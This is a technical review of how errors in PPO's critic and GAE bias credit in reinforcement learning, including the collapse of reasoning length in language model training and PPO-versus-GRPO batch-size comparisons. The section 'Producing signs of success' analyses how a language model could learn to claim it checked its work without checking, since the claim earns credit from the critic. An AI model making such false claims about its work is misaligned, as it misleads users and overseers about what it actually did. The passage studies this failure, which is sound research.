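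In five exploration tasks, the negative shift helped a deep Q-learning agent. A standard curiosity bonus, which is a positive reward for new states, made the same agent perform worse than having no bonus, but the bonus helped when it was shifted below zero. The positive shift helped when agents learned from a fixed dataset, where avoiding unfamiliar actions is an advantage because the agent can't try them and correct its mistakes.

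Part of the exploration result may have another explanation. In a task that ends at a goal, a penalty on every step also gives the agent a real incentive to finish quickly, so the shift may have changed more than the starting values.

Optimistic value estimates should attract an agent to new states less strongly with GAE than with Q-learning. A Q-learning agent compares the values of all its actions, including ones it has never tried, so a high initial value can attract it to a new state. A PPO policy gets credit only for actions it has sampled, so an optimistic critic can encourage it to return to a new state but can't lead it there the first time. Sun and colleagues make a similar distinction between optimistic initial values and curiosity bonuses, which an agent must find before they can influence it.

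If the critic overestimates all states equally, the agent has no reason to prefer new ones. That preference appears only after training lowers the values of familiar states but leaves those of unfamiliar states too high, and it fades with further visits. *Optimistic Temporal Difference Learning for 2048* (2021) describes this cycle in a game-playing agent, where each visit lowers an optimistic estimate and makes less explored actions look better in comparison.

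### Producing signs of success

A critic may predict success from features that accompany it without causing it. This can happen even if its predictions are correct on average.

Suppose half of a language model's attempts at a problem are sound and succeed 90% of the time, while the other half are flawed and succeed 10% of the time. The model writes that it has checked its work in 80% of the sound attempts and 20% of the flawed ones. If the critic can't distinguish sound reasoning from flawed reasoning, its best prediction of the probability of success is 0.74 when the model says it has checked its work and 0.26 when it doesn't. These predictions are perfectly calibrated, since 74% of the attempts that include the statement succeed.

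Now suppose the policy adds the phrase without checking anything. The true chance of success stays at 90% or 10%, but the critic's prediction is 0.48 higher than it would be without the phrase. With 20 tokens remaining, γ = 1 and λ = 0.95, the phrase gains 0.31 in average credit. It gains this credit in both sound and flawed attempts, so training would make it more common in both.

The phrase would then become a worse predictor. If the policy wrote it in 80% of both kinds of attempt, the success rate would be 50% with or without it, and a critic that had learned this would give it no further credit. But nothing would make the policy drop the phrase unless using it lowered the reward, so the habit could persist after the critic's error was corrected.

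This prediction requires a critic that detects a sign of success but misses the cause, and a policy that can produce the sign without the cause. *Privy to the Foil* (2026) offers evidence that critics miss important differences between states. It found that a PPO critic's predictions for a language model were widely scattered around estimates from sampled continuations, particularly for states of intermediate value. But the scatter could be noise, and the comparison doesn't show that the critic was following misleading signs.

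*Optimistic Policy Regularization* (Pham, Vaze and Chin, 2026) provides a partial analogue. It adds a reward for actions that are more common in an agent's best episodes than in its recent behaviour. In one of the paper's tests, each episode lasts ten steps, and the first action determines both whether the episode succeeds and which actions follow. The later actions are therefore signs of success but not causes of it. This added reward depends on how often each action occurs, regardless of when.

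After 20 updates, the agent's success rate was 0.858 without the bonus and 0.102 when the researchers applied the bonus only to the first action. In a related set of tasks, they trace this kind of failure to later actions that consistently mark success but are the opposite of the first action that caused it. When they added the bonus at every step and let GAE carry it back, the success rate rose to 0.983, because these later signs of success then gave credit to the first action that had produced them. A sign of success can therefore help training when the policy can obtain it only by succeeding, but it becomes misleading when the policy can produce it without succeeding.

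### When the critic's prediction changes late

Credit can also go to the wrong action by chance. Suppose an action makes success certain, but the critic's prediction stays at 0 for another 20 steps and then jumps to 1. With γ = 1 and λ = 0.95, GAE gives the action that caused the success a credit of only (γλ)²⁰ ≈ 0.36, while the action taken at the moment of the jump gets the full 1.

The true cause gets low credit every time, so this error is a bias. The later actions get high credit by luck. If the jump would have come whatever the agent did at that step, this credit cancels in the average gradient, but the update from each batch still favours whichever actions the policy happened to sample.

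*Beyond variance reduction* (Chung, Thomas and colleagues, 2020) shows how a policy can get stuck on an action it happened to sample early. When the critic's value is too low, it can give every sampled action positive credit, which makes that action more likely. The policy may then keep repeating the action and stop trying the alternatives, which Chung and colleagues call committal behaviour. A value that is too high makes sampled actions less likely, so the policy keeps trying others.

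They tested this by raising or lowering the baseline. In one task, an agent chose among three actions with rewards of 1, 0.7 and 0, and the best action started with a probability of only 0.6%. They set the baseline 0.5 above or below the value that minimized variance, so the gradient had the same variance in both cases. With the higher baseline, all 15 runs found the best action. With the lower one, some runs settled on the action worth 0.7.

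The same happened in a grid of four rooms, with goals worth 0.3 and 0.6 in the nearer rooms and 1 in the farthest. The agent received exact action values, so the baseline was the only source of error. When the researchers lowered the baseline by 1, the agent settled on a policy that reached no goal within the time limit. Higher baselines led to better returns and more varied behaviour, although the policies didn't fully converge.

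These experiments used the natural policy gradient, which makes large changes to the probabilities of rare actions. Chung and colleagues prove that with the ordinary policy gradient, a two-action version eventually reaches the best action, though it can remain stuck for a long time. *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) shows that using the true value as the baseline can ensure that even the natural gradient converges to the best policy.

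GAE reduces this effect in one common case. If the critic is wrong by c in every unfinished state and γ = 1, the error in the present state contributes −c to the credit and the errors in the n later states contribute (1 − λⁿ)c, for a total of −λⁿc. At λ = 0.95, this total is almost zero when the episode ends 100 steps later, while at λ = 1 it is −c. Raising λ to 1 removes the bias but leaves more of this baseline error in each sample. Subtracting the average credit of each batch, as many PPO implementations do, removes an error shared by all states but not one that varies between them.

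A late change in the critic's prediction biases credit if the agent can influence its timing. Suppose success is already certain, but the critic will go on predicting 0 for another 20 states unless the agent does something that makes the success obvious. That action gains 0.64 in average credit at λ = 0.95, even though it has no effect on the outcome. When failure is already certain, an action that keeps the critic's prediction from falling for 20 more states also gains 0.64. Both results follow from the formula, but they need a direct test.

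### Experiments with a known error

Pham and colleagues' method lets us see what a wrong bonus does after GAE spreads it over earlier actions. A critic error e(s′) acts like a bonus of γ(1 − λ)e(s′), so at γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.95, an error of about 0.2 acts like a wrong bonus of 0.01 per step.

In the ten-step task, the researchers corrupted the bonus by reversing 75% of the success labels used to choose the best episodes, so that it mostly favoured actions from failed episodes. The success rate after 20 updates fell from 0.858 to 0.053. The harm was less extreme in 1,000 randomized versions of the task, where fully reversing the ranking of episodes lowered the success rate in 77% of versions, and by an average of 0.057 across all 1,000. These tests used simplified updates without PPO's clipping or normalization.

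The researchers also added a bias directly to the advantage estimates. In 250 small random tasks, a program used these estimates to decide whether adding the bonus would help the policy. With random errors alone and 1,024 samples, 2.5% of its decisions were harmful. When they shifted the estimates in the bonus's favour by half their typical size, 49.2% were harmful. The test measured single decisions, not a full training run, but it shows how an error that favours particular actions can do damage that random errors of similar size do not.

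### When the effect is reliable

Three conditions have to hold before a critic error will reliably reinforce a behaviour.

The error has to persist to reinforce a behaviour reliably. Pham and colleagues tested a reversed bonus in 120 small tasks. With a permanent bonus, the policies ended with a progress score of −0.80, compared with 0.995 without the bonus. When the bonus faded to zero over 40 updates, the score recovered to 0.990. When it faded over 100 updates, the score was 0.932 at the end of the test.

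A critic error that shrinks during training should behave in much the same way. Suppose the critic's errors initially favour the worse of two actions by 0.4, and 64% of this remains in the credit, giving a bias of 0.256. If the better action is actually better by 0.1 and the error halves every 50 updates, training favours the worse action for about 68 updates before favouring the better one. Recovery can still be slow if the policy rarely tries the better action by then.

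A critic's error can reliably reinforce a behaviour only if the error depends on the action, because errors that follow every available action equally cancel, as shown earlier. The affected actions are those that move the agent into or out of a region where the critic is wrong, including actions that end the episode.

**The resulting bias has to exceed the true advantage gap to favour a worse action over a better one.** A smaller bias only slows learning. But many behaviours make no difference to the reward, so their true gap is zero and any bias in their favour, however small, will reinforce them for as long as it lasts. Examples may include waiting a few steps before finishing, or adding a phrase to an answer that is already complete.

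## What has critic error done to language models in training?

Researchers have linked critic errors to two failures in language model training. In the first, at λ = 0.95, the critic scored unfinished text too low, and the model stopped producing long reasoning and answered almost immediately. Critic errors can bias the policy directly at this setting. In the second, at λ = 1, the critic overrated answers that were likely to fail and underrated those likely to succeed, and the model solved fewer distinct problems than one trained with a better critic. The cause of this failure is harder to establish because critic errors can't bias the average gradient at λ = 1.

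### The collapse in answer length

Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, describe training runs in which PPO made a language model worse. "Long-CoT" is short for long chain of thought, the extended reasoning that a model writes before its final answer. The researchers trained Qwen2.5 32B, a model with 32 billion parameters, mostly on problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a difficult school competition. They first fine-tuned the model on a few dozen examples to write its reasoning between two markers and then give its answer. A program checked only the answer and gave a reward of +1 if it was correct and −1 if it was wrong. The discount was 1 and λ was 0.95.

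As soon as training began, the model's answers became much shorter and its accuracy on test problems fell. The reward was an unlikely cause, because the checking program did not give higher scores to short answers. Yuan and colleagues therefore plotted credit against token position and found that tokens nearer the start of an answer received more positive credit.

They then tried two repairs. Critic pretraining trains the critic on answers from a frozen policy before the policy starts to change. The other repair trains the critic on complete returns throughout, while the policy's credit keeps a λ below 1. With a context of about 8,000 tokens, the AIME results were:

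| Method | Correct on one attempt (pass@1) | Correct at least once in 32 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 5.6% | 36.7% |
| PPO with critic pretraining | 29.4% | 66.7% |
| PPO with both repairs | 41.9% | 76.6% |
| GRPO (no critic) | 35.8% | 63.0% |

The damage extended beyond mathematics. On a set of graduate-level science questions, PPO scored 38.7% without the repairs and 48.6% with both. The same group saw the collapse again in *VAPO* (2025), where standard PPO produced a model that answered questions without reasoning.

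### Starting a critic from a reward model

The critic in the failed runs began as a copy of a reward model. The book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes this initialization as standard practice since InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained on human preferences. *Tulu 3* (2024) kept the practice even when a program checked the answers instead of a reward model.

A reward model and a critic both turn text into a number, but a reward model's training uses only the score at the final token. That training does not determine the scores at earlier tokens, which a critic needs.

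*The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2024) shows the scores a small reward model gave at each token of one answer. Most of the scores shown were between −4 and −7, but the score rose to 0.24 at the last token of text and 0.65 at the marker that ends the answer. Scores before the end marker were almost entirely negative for every policy and reward model the researchers checked. Such scores are far too low as predictions of the final reward.

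The same paper nevertheless recommends starting the critic from the reward model, because this can greatly improve the first policy updates. Its models wrote summaries of at most 53 tokens, and that short length probably made the practice much safer, because the final reward could still reach and correct the critic's predictions early in the summary.

### How the final reward fades

With γ = 1, a single reward R at the last token T enters GAE only through the last TD error, so its contribution to the credit at token t is

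λ^(T−t) R

At λ = 0.95, the token 20 places before the end receives 36% of the reward. That share falls to 0.6% at 100 places and to less than one part in 100 billion at 500. The first token of a 53-token summary still receives about 7%.

Yuan and colleagues call this reward signal decay. It affects the critic as well as the policy when the critic's targets come from GAE. The decay does harm only when the critic is wrong. Credit early in a long answer then consists almost entirely of changes in the critic's wrong predictions, and the outcome that could correct those predictions barely affects them.

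The correction is even slower at λ = 0.95 than in the earlier example with λ = 0.99. It moves back from the end of the answer by only about 20 tokens per training round, so after 100 rounds, about half the error would remain 2,000 tokens from the end. By then, a real policy would have changed a great deal.

### Why the answers became shorter

Yuan and colleagues attribute the collapse to the critic's predictions, which start low and rise as the answer becomes more complete, so the TD errors tend to be positive. GAE adds up these errors, which inflates the credit of early tokens. The model therefore comes to favour early tokens, and its answers get shorter.

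The formula does produce the inflated credit. If the critic's predictions wrongly rise by 0.01 per token, then at λ = 0.95 a token far from the end receives about 0.2 in undeserved credit. But the last step of the explanation doesn't follow, because the policy chooses among possible next tokens in the same state, not between an early token and a late one. Any credit that all the possible next tokens share contributes zero to the average gradient in each state, so it cancels even though one network produces every token.

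The bias formula suggests a more complete explanation, though this is an inference that Yuan and colleagues didn't test. A critic that underrates all unfinished text by c penalizes continuing but not stopping, because an action that leads to n more unfinished states loses (1 − λⁿ)c in average credit, as shown earlier.

Suppose a model can answer now with a 30% chance of being right, or reason for 100 more tokens and raise the chance to 60%. With rewards of +1 and −1, stopping is worth −0.4 and continuing is worth +0.2, so continuing is better by 0.6. Now suppose the critic gives every unfinished state a value of −2, which underrates the states after continuing by 2.2. At λ = 0.95, this error lowers the average credit for continuing by 2.19. Stopping then gets about 1.6 more credit than continuing, so training makes stopping more likely.

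In practice, the model has to close its reasoning and write an answer before it can stop. If that takes 10 tokens, stopping loses 0.40c, while reasoning for another 100 tokens first loses almost all of c. Stopping therefore still has an advantage of about 0.6c.

This bias is strong only near a possible ending, but a reasoning model can begin to wrap up after almost any sentence, so the bias can affect that choice repeatedly. The model should therefore learn to answer with little or no reasoning, which matches the behaviour in the later ByteDance runs.

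The collapse could also protect the error that caused it, because the critic then sees fewer examples of long reasoning that ends in success.

An experiment could test this account by keeping the critic copied from the reward model but computing the policy's credit with λ = 1. The bias against continuing would disappear, while the error in the baseline would remain. If answers still collapsed, the cause would have to be something else, such as noise or clipping.

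### What the repairs establish

Critic pretraining stopped the collapse in length. This is stronger evidence than the plot of credit against position because it comes from changing the critic's starting point. Removing pretraining from the later ByteDance method brought the collapse back, which makes a chance result unlikely. But pretraining changes all of the critic's predictions at once, so its success doesn't show whether the low values biased the choice between stopping and continuing or did harm in some other way.

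The amount of pretraining mattered too. After 100 steps of policy training, the AIME pass@1 score was 20.6% with 50 steps of critic pretraining, 30.1% with 100 and 25.1% with 150. The critic's loss fell quickly at first and then more slowly. Yuan and colleagues think the critic first learned the general range of the returns and later learned which tokens improve the chance of success. They suggest that overfitting lowered the score at 150 steps, but the test had only a few dozen problems, so the drop could also be noise.

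The benefit of the other repair is harder to interpret. Adding it to critic pretraining raised the AIME score from 29.4% to 41.9%, and the researchers attribute the gain to removing the decay from the critic's targets. However, three of the four scores published for pretraining alone are identical to those of a run that used λ = 1 for both the policy and the critic. If these were the same run, the critic was already learning from complete returns before the repair was added, and the extra 12.5 percentage points would have come from lowering the policy's λ.

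### Does an arbitrary critic add bias?

To justify using different values of λ for the policy and the critic, Yuan and colleagues argue that the policy can use an arbitrary value function without additional bias. They write the credit as a weighted average of k-step returns, minus V̂(sₜ), and then drop V̂(sₜ) because a baseline doesn't change the average gradient.

That step is correct, but each k-step return that stops before the end of the answer contains another prediction, V̂(sₜ₊ₖ). That prediction depends on the action at step t, so it isn't a baseline and its error can bias the gradient.

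Suppose a critic gives −1 to every partial answer. One action leads to certain success 100 tokens later and another to certain failure, so their true returns differ by 2. Only the complete return includes the reward, and at λ = 0.95 its weight is 0.95⁹⁹, or about 0.006. The expected credits of the two actions therefore differ by only about 0.012, so this critic removes more than 99% of the difference.

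The claim that every critic is safe also conflicts with the paper's own diagnosis that a critic copied from a reward model was unsafe.

The bias in the advantage estimate depends on the critic's errors, the policy's λ and the discount, but not directly on the λ used to train the critic. Using a separate λ for the critic therefore does not itself add bias, and it can reduce the bias if it makes the critic more accurate.

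### A miscalibrated critic at λ = 1

The experiments in *Start Classifying* (August 2026) already included critic pretraining, and the critic started as a copy of the pretrained language model rather than a reward model. The main experiments trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on mathematics problems, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Both γ and λ were 1, so the credit at each token was the final reward minus the critic's prediction.

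The researchers compared an ordinary critic, which outputs one number and learns by squared error, with a categorical critic, which divides the range from −0.1 to 1.1 into 101 bins and predicts a probability for each. During training, a method called HL-Gauss spreads the categorical critic's target over two or three bins around the return. PPO uses only the average of the predicted distribution, so it treats the two critics the same way.

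To measure the critics' errors, the researchers sampled 64 answers to each problem in the 2024 AIME and chose four points in each answer. They generated 256 continuations from each of the resulting 7,680 partial answers and used the share that succeeded as an estimate of the true value. The ordinary critic's predictions were too high where success was unlikely and too low where it was likely.

Any critic that misses relevant information, like the one in the two-step task that predicted 0.5 for every state, will show some of this pattern. But the ordinary critic also had a larger calibration error, which is the gap between its predictions and the average success rate among states that received similar predictions. The categorical critic reduced this error by 18%, to 0.21, which is still large. It improved most on the ordinary critic where the true chance of success was below one half. There,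 its Brier score, a mean squared error for predicted probabilities, was 0.121, compared with 0.296 for the ordinary critic.

The two critics also produced different credit on the 2024 AIME problems:

| Training step | Ordinary critic, successes | Ordinary critic, failures | Categorical critic, successes | Categorical critic, failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | +0.777 | −0.104 | +0.670 | −0.226 |
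| 90 | +0.512 | −0.404 | +0.527 | −0.360 |
| 150 | +0.312 | −0.538 | +0.472 | −0.403 |
| 300 | +0.227 | −0.597 | +0.458 | −0.466 |

By step 300, the average blame the ordinary critic gave a failure was 2.63 times the average credit it gave a success. *Start Classifying* treats a ratio near 1 as a sign of a balanced signal, but the correct ratio depends on how often the model succeeds. With an exact critic, credit averages to zero over all sampled answers, so if a share p of them succeed, the ratio of average blame to average credit is p/(1 − p). A ratio of 2.63 would be correct at a success rate of 72%, and a ratio of 1 at 50%.

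The two policies had similar accuracy on the 2024 AIME, 34.3% with the ordinary critic and 35.2% with the categorical one. The credit averages exclude problems that a model always or never solved, so the relevant success rates differed from these, but it is unlikely that one was 72% and the other 50%. At least one critic was therefore probably wrong on average, and the calibration test suggests it was the ordinary one. The ordinary critic's ratio rose from 0.13 to 2.63 during training, but not all of that rise is error, because the correct ratio also rises as a model improves.

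### Higher accuracy, fewer problems solved

*Start Classifying* tested the trained models on five mathematics competitions. It measured average accuracy and pass@256, the share of problems a model solves at least once in 256 attempts.

| Training | Average accuracy | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 4.62% | 40.74% |
| PPO, ordinary critic | 15.88% | 38.48% |
| PPO, two-category critic | 15.50% | 45.67% |
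| PPO, categorical critic | 18.74% | 48.06% |
| DAPO, a method without a critic | 16.00% | 42.34% |

PPO with the ordinary critic more than tripled the model's accuracy, but pass@256 fell slightly below the base model's. The fall came from only a few problems. On the 2024 AIME, for example, the base model solved 22 of the 30 problems at least once and the PPO model solved 19. The gap between the ordinary and categorical critics was larger, and it also appeared with a different model, Qwen3-4B-Base, where the categorical critic raised pass@256 from 53.40% to 57.13%.

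The paper suggests that pass@256 improved so much because it is very sensitive to rare successes. If the chance of solving a hard problem on one attempt rises from 0.1% to 0.3%, average accuracy barely changes, but the chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts rises from 23% to 54%.

The paper's explanation is that the ordinary critic's values were too high for partial answers that were likely to fail, so the rare successes that followed them received too little credit. The paper describes its calibration and credit measurements as diagnostic and doesn't claim that unequal credit is the only cause of the difference between the policies.

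The two-category critic classifies partial answers as future successes or failures. The policy trained with it had a much higher pass@256 than the ordinary critic's policy but slightly lower average accuracy. The way a critic learns can therefore affect the two measures differently, and better calibration alone may not explain both results.

### What survives if the baseline cancels

At λ = 1, the critic is only a baseline, so giving rare successes less credit doesn't weaken the average update towards them. Suppose one action always succeeds, another always fails, and the policy chooses the successful one 10% of the time. An exact critic predicts 0.1 and gives credits of +0.9 for success and −0.1 for failure. A critic that predicts 0.5 gives +0.5 and −0.5. *Don't Let Gains FADE* (2026) gives the general formula for a baseline that exceeds the success rate p by δ: successes receive 1 − p −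 δ and failures receive −(p + δ).

If one parameter sets the log-odds of the successful action, the gradient of the log-probability is 0.9 for that action and −0.1 for the other. The average updates are

Exact critic: 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.9 × (−0.1) × (−0.1) = 0.09

Critic predicting 0.5: 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.9 × (−0.5) × (−0.1) = 0.09

With the wrong critic, less of the update comes from rewarding success and more from penalizing failure, but the total is the same. In this example, the wrong critic even halves the standard deviation of a single update, from 0.24 to 0.12.

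PPO also often subtracts the average credit of a batch. This removes the overall imbalance between successes and failures, although *Start Classifying* argues that it doesn't. For example, if half of the answers in a batch succeed, with credits of +0.227 for successes and −0.597 for failures, the average is −0.185, and subtracting it gives +0.412 and −0.412. The only error that remains is the variation in the critic's error between states.

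Three effects could still harm the policy at λ = 1.

**Errors in the baseline can make the policy settle too early.** Chung and colleagues found that a policy tends to repeat whatever actions it has sampled when the baseline underrates a state, and to keep trying alternatives when the baseline overrates it. They also proved that noise alone can't explain this. In one task with three actions, the natural policy gradient can settle on a worse action with the least noisy baseline, but always reaches the best action with a noisier one.

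This finding fits poorly with the paper's explanation for the low pass@256. An ordinary critic that overrates likely failures should keep the policy varied on hard problems, which matter most for pass@256. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* (2025) also supports this. Models trained only on penalties for wrong answers improved at every number of attempts, while those trained only on rewards for correct answers solved fewer problems when they had many attempts. Extra blame for failures is therefore unlikely to have caused the loss of variety.

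Errors earlier in training are another possibility. At step 30, the ordinary critic's credits would have been correct on average if the success rate had been 12%, and the categorical critic's if it had been 25%. If the two policies were still similar and the higher figure was closer to the truth, the ordinary critic was underrating many states. Its policy might then have settled on the first methods that worked. This is speculation, because the average credits don't show which critic was right at that point.

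**Reused data can stop the baseline from cancelling.** PPO makes several updates with the same batch, and after the first of them the policy π differs from the policy μ that generated the data. Without a correction for this difference, a critic error e in a state adds

−e Σₐ μ(a | s) ∇ log π(a | s)

to the average update. The sum is zero when π and μ are the same. Otherwise, it is the direction that would train π to imitate μ, so an overrated state pushes the policy away from its older behaviour and an underrated state pulls it back. *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient* (2026) shows that deliberately lowering the baseline has this second effect and keeps the policy close to its data. PPO multiplies each update by π/μ, which restores the cancellation except where clipping removes some of the terms. How much this mattered in the categorical-critic experiments is unknown.

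**Errors that vary between states can add noise.** The two-action example shows that a wrong baseline doesn't always do so, but a poor critic generally removes less of the noise in the returns. *TPPO* found evidence of critic errors that could have this effect. It estimated true values at nine points in each answer and checked whether the critic's prediction moved in the right direction from one point to the next. The critic was right 50.3% of the time at the first checkpoint and 45.9% at the last, no better than guessing. When the model wrongly concluded in one answer that an equation had a single solution, the estimated chance of success fell by 99 percentage points, but the critic's prediction rose by 4.

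Such errors cancel over many answers at λ = 1, but a critic redesigned to follow these changes still led to a better policy. With the redesigned critic, an 8-billion-parameter model averaged 45.9% accuracy on seven mathematics tests, compared with 37.5% for standard PPO. This result and the categorical-critic study suggest that a better critic can help even at λ = 1, where there is no bootstrapping bias to remove, but neither study isolates how.

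### Would an exact critic discourage useful mistakes?

One argument against using a critic applies even if the critic is exact. An exact critic would give a flawed reasoning step a lower value than a correct one, so training would make the flawed step less likely. But a model may need to make mistakes to learn how to notice and repair them. If training instead rewards the whole answer whenever the result is correct, it reinforces the mistake together with the recovery.

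This is true of a single successful answer but not of the average. Suppose a model succeeds 60% of the time from some point, but only 30% of the time after a particular mistake. An exact critic gives the mistake an advantage of −0.3. A method without a critic can use 0.6 as its baseline. The mistake then receives +0.4 in the 30% of cases where the model recovers and −0.6 in the other 70%. This estimate is noisier than the exact critic's, but it also averages to −0.3.

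Training with an exact critic also doesn't discourage recovery. If the model makes the mistake and then finds a correction that raises its chance of success from 30% to 90%, the correction has an advantage of +0.6. Training makes the mistake less likely and the correction more likely. An attempt that fails but rules out a wrong approach may not lower the chance of success, and in that case an exact critic wouldn't give it a negative advantage.

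The argument is right about one limit of the advantage. The true value is defined under the current policy, so it doesn't include what the model could learn from practice. If mistakes become rare before the model has learned to recover from them, it loses the chance to get better at recovering. With practice, the same exploratory step might later have led to success 80% of the time. This limit applies to policy gradients with or without a critic. A critic can make it matter sooner, though, because less noisy credit suppresses a currently unhelpful step more consistently, leaving fewer lucky successes to keep it in use.

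In the ByteDance experiments, pretraining the critic stopped the collapse in answer length, and PPO with both repairs scored higher on AIME than GRPO. The experiments so far don't suggest that better critics prevent long reasoning.

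## Does more data remove the bias?

Collecting more episodes for each policy update averages out the noise in the credit but leaves the bias from the critic's errors. With large enough batches, a noisy method with little bias can therefore outperform a less noisy, more biased one. The bias shrinks only if the extra data also makes the critic more accurate.

In the earlier example, the better of two actions succeeds 60% of the time and the worse one 50%, but the critic predicts 0.5 after the better action and 0.8 after the worse one. Suppose the reward comes 100 steps later. At λ = 1, the credit depends on the outcomes. With 100 samples of each action, the worse one looks better by chance about 7% of the time, and with 1,000 this almost never happens. At λ = 0.95, the outcome has a weight of only 0.6%. The worse action gets more credit even when it fails and the better one succeeds, so a million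 samples would give the same wrong ranking.

### Alignment and noise scale

Write g for the true policy gradient and ĝ for an estimate from one episode, with bias b and variance σ². The average over a batch of B independent episodes has a mean squared error of

‖b‖² + σ²/B

Only the second term shrinks as the batch grows.

In *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, Wei and colleagues measure the gradient's direction instead of its squared error, because common optimizers largely ignore its length. Squared error can also count a harmless change in length as bias. For example, GRPO's baseline includes the reward of the answer that receives the credit, so with G answers per prompt, its average gradient is 1 − 1/G times the true one. With 16 answers, the average gradient is about 6% too short but points in exactly the right direction.

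They use two measures. The alignment c is the cosine of the angle between the average estimate and the true gradient:

c = cos( E[ĝ], g )

An alignment of 1 means the average direction is correct. At 0.8, the average direction is off by 37 degrees, and a small step along it improves the expected return 80% as much as an equally long step along the true gradient.

The noise scale ν compares the variance with the squared length of the average estimate:

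ν = σ² / ‖E[ĝ]‖²

At a batch size of ν, the noise is typically as large as the average gradient itself.

The part of a batch's gradient that points along g has an average length of c‖E[ĝ]‖. Noise makes the whole gradient longer, with a typical length of ‖E[ĝ]‖√(1 + ν/B). Dividing the first by the second gives the approximate expected cosine between a batch's gradient and the true one:

c / √(1 + ν/B)

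As B grows, this approaches the alignment c, so no amount of data can push it past c. If c is negative, as it would be for a policy that could choose only between the two actions above, larger batches make the update point the wrong way more consistently.

### Where the noisier method overtakes

Suppose that GRPO has an alignment of 1 and a noise scale of 4,000, while heavily bootstrapped PPO has an alignment of 0.8 and a noise scale of 1,000. Setting their expected cosines equal gives the crossover batch size:

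B* = (0.8² × 4,000 − 1² × 1,000) / (1² − 0.8²) ≈ 4,333

The table adds a lightly bootstrapped version of PPO with an alignment of 0.98 and a noise scale of 2,000.

| Batch size | GRPO | PPO, heavy bootstrapping | PPO, light bootstrapping |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 0.13 | 0.20 | 0.17 |
| 1,024 | 0.45 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| 4,333 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.81 |
| 16,384 | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.93 |
| 65,536 | 0.97 | 0.79 | 0.97 |
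| Unlimited | 1 | 0.80 | 0.98 |

GRPO overtakes the lightly bootstrapped version only at a batch size of about 46,500, and even unlimited data would put it ahead by 0.02. A training experiment could easily miss a difference that small, so a tie at large batch sizes doesn't prove that PPO's gradient is unbiased. GRPO would never overtake PPO if they had the same alignment and PPO had less noise.

### How the methods compared in training

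Wei and colleagues tested this account in more than 1,200 training runs, 96 of them with language models. PPO and GRPO shared the same policy objective and differed in how they calculated credit. The tasks were:

- **Pendulum.** The policy controls one motor to swing up and steady a pole.
- **HalfCheetah.** The policy controls a simulated runner with six motors. Episodes in both control tasks lasted 5, 25 or 200 steps, with a single reward at the end. Each setting had five random seeds and batches of up to 65,536 episodes.
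- **Mathematics.** A 3-billion-parameter model wrote answers of up to 4,096 tokens. Each setting had three seeds and batches of 4 to 4,096 answers.
- **Terminal agents.** A 4-billion-parameter model completed computer tasks by running commands, over as many as 64 turns and 65,536 tokens. Each setting had one seed and batches of 128 to 2,048 attempts.

PPO was run with three levels of bootstrapping, with λ adjusted to the episode's length. In long episodes, the observed return had a weight of about 0.005%, 14% or 51% in the first action's credit. The critics always learned from complete returns.

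A method led if its average score was higher than the other's by more than twice the standard error of the difference. Otherwise, the two tied. In the table below, "GRPO from 256" means that GRPO led at a batch size of 256 and at every larger size tested. "Tie from 256" means that PPO no longer led at 256 or at any larger size tested, and that the two methods tied at the largest size.

| Task | PPO with 0.005% | PPO with 14% | PPO with 51% |
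|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, 5 steps | GRPO from 4 | GRPO from 4 | GRPO from 4 |
| Pendulum, 25 steps | GRPO from 256 | GRPO from 1,024 | GRPO from 1,024 |
| Pendulum, 200 steps | GRPO from 65,536 | Tie from 65,536 | Tie from 65,536 |
| HalfCheetah, 5 steps | GRPO from 16 | GRPO from 16 | GRPO from 16 |
| HalfCheetah, 25 steps | GRPO from 4,096 | Tie from 16,384 | PPO still ahead |
| HalfCheetah, 200 steps | Tie from 256 | PPO still ahead | PPO still ahead |
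| Mathematics | GRPO from 1,024 | Tie from 1,024 | Tie from 256 |
| Terminal agents | Not tested | Tie from 2,048 | Tie from 2,048 |

PPO generally led at the smallest batch sizes, although GRPO led at every batch size in the five-step pendulum task. As batch size increased, GRPO overtook the heavily bootstrapped version of PPO in six of seven settings. Against the two PPO versions that bootstrapped less, 10 of 16 comparisons ended in a tie or with PPO still ahead.

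The mathematics scores, averaged over five test sets, show the ceiling most clearly:

| Batch size | GRPO | PPO with 0.005% | PPO with 14% | PPO with 51% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 40.3% | 42.4% | 43.0% | 41.5% |
| 64 | 44.9% | 45.9% | 45.7% | 45.8% |
| 1,024 | 48.3% | 46.3% | 48.1% | 47.9% |
| 4,096 | 48.1% | 46.9% | 48.2% | 48.1% |

Raising the batch size from 64 to 4,096 improved GRPO by 3.2 percentage points but heavily bootstrapped PPO by only 1.0. The PPO versions with less bootstrapping gained 2.5 and 2.3 points.

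In the control tasks, PPO with λ = 1 scored within 0.004 of the version with 51%, on a 0-to-1 scale, at every batch size. PPO's lasting lead in the longer HalfCheetah tasks therefore doesn't seem to depend on bootstrapping. A critic used only as a baseline can still reduce noise, and it adds no bias that would let GRPO overtake PPO.

The terminal results are less certain. PPO's best version led by 4.7 points at a batch size of 128 and 5.9 points at 512, and all three methods were within 0.6 points at 2,048. Each setting had only one training run, so the error margins cover repeated tests of the same trained model but don't include variation between training runs.

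A critic also requires computation. In the terminal tasks, PPO with 14% and batches of 128 scored slightly higher than GRPO with batches of 512, and used an estimated 91 GPU-hours compared with GRPO's 342. Pretraining the critic took about 50 more hours, but the total is still less than half of GRPO's. With batches of 2,048, GRPO matched PPO using 18% to 29% less computation.

### Measuring the gradients directly

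In the control tasks, Wei and colleagues froze the policy at several points in training and estimated its true gradient from about two million episodes. They then measured each method's alignment and noise scale with batches of 65,536 episodes. They used these two numbers in the cosine formula to predict the results at smaller batch sizes, with a median error of 0.003 in HalfCheetah and 0.015 in Pendulum.

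In HalfCheetah, PPO's alignment was below GRPO's at every measurement from update 500 to update 5,000. PPO lost more alignment over training when it bootstrapped heavily than when it bootstrapped lightly. One possible but untested reason is that the true differences between actions shrink as a policy improves, so a critic error of constant size would turn the gradient further from its true direction.

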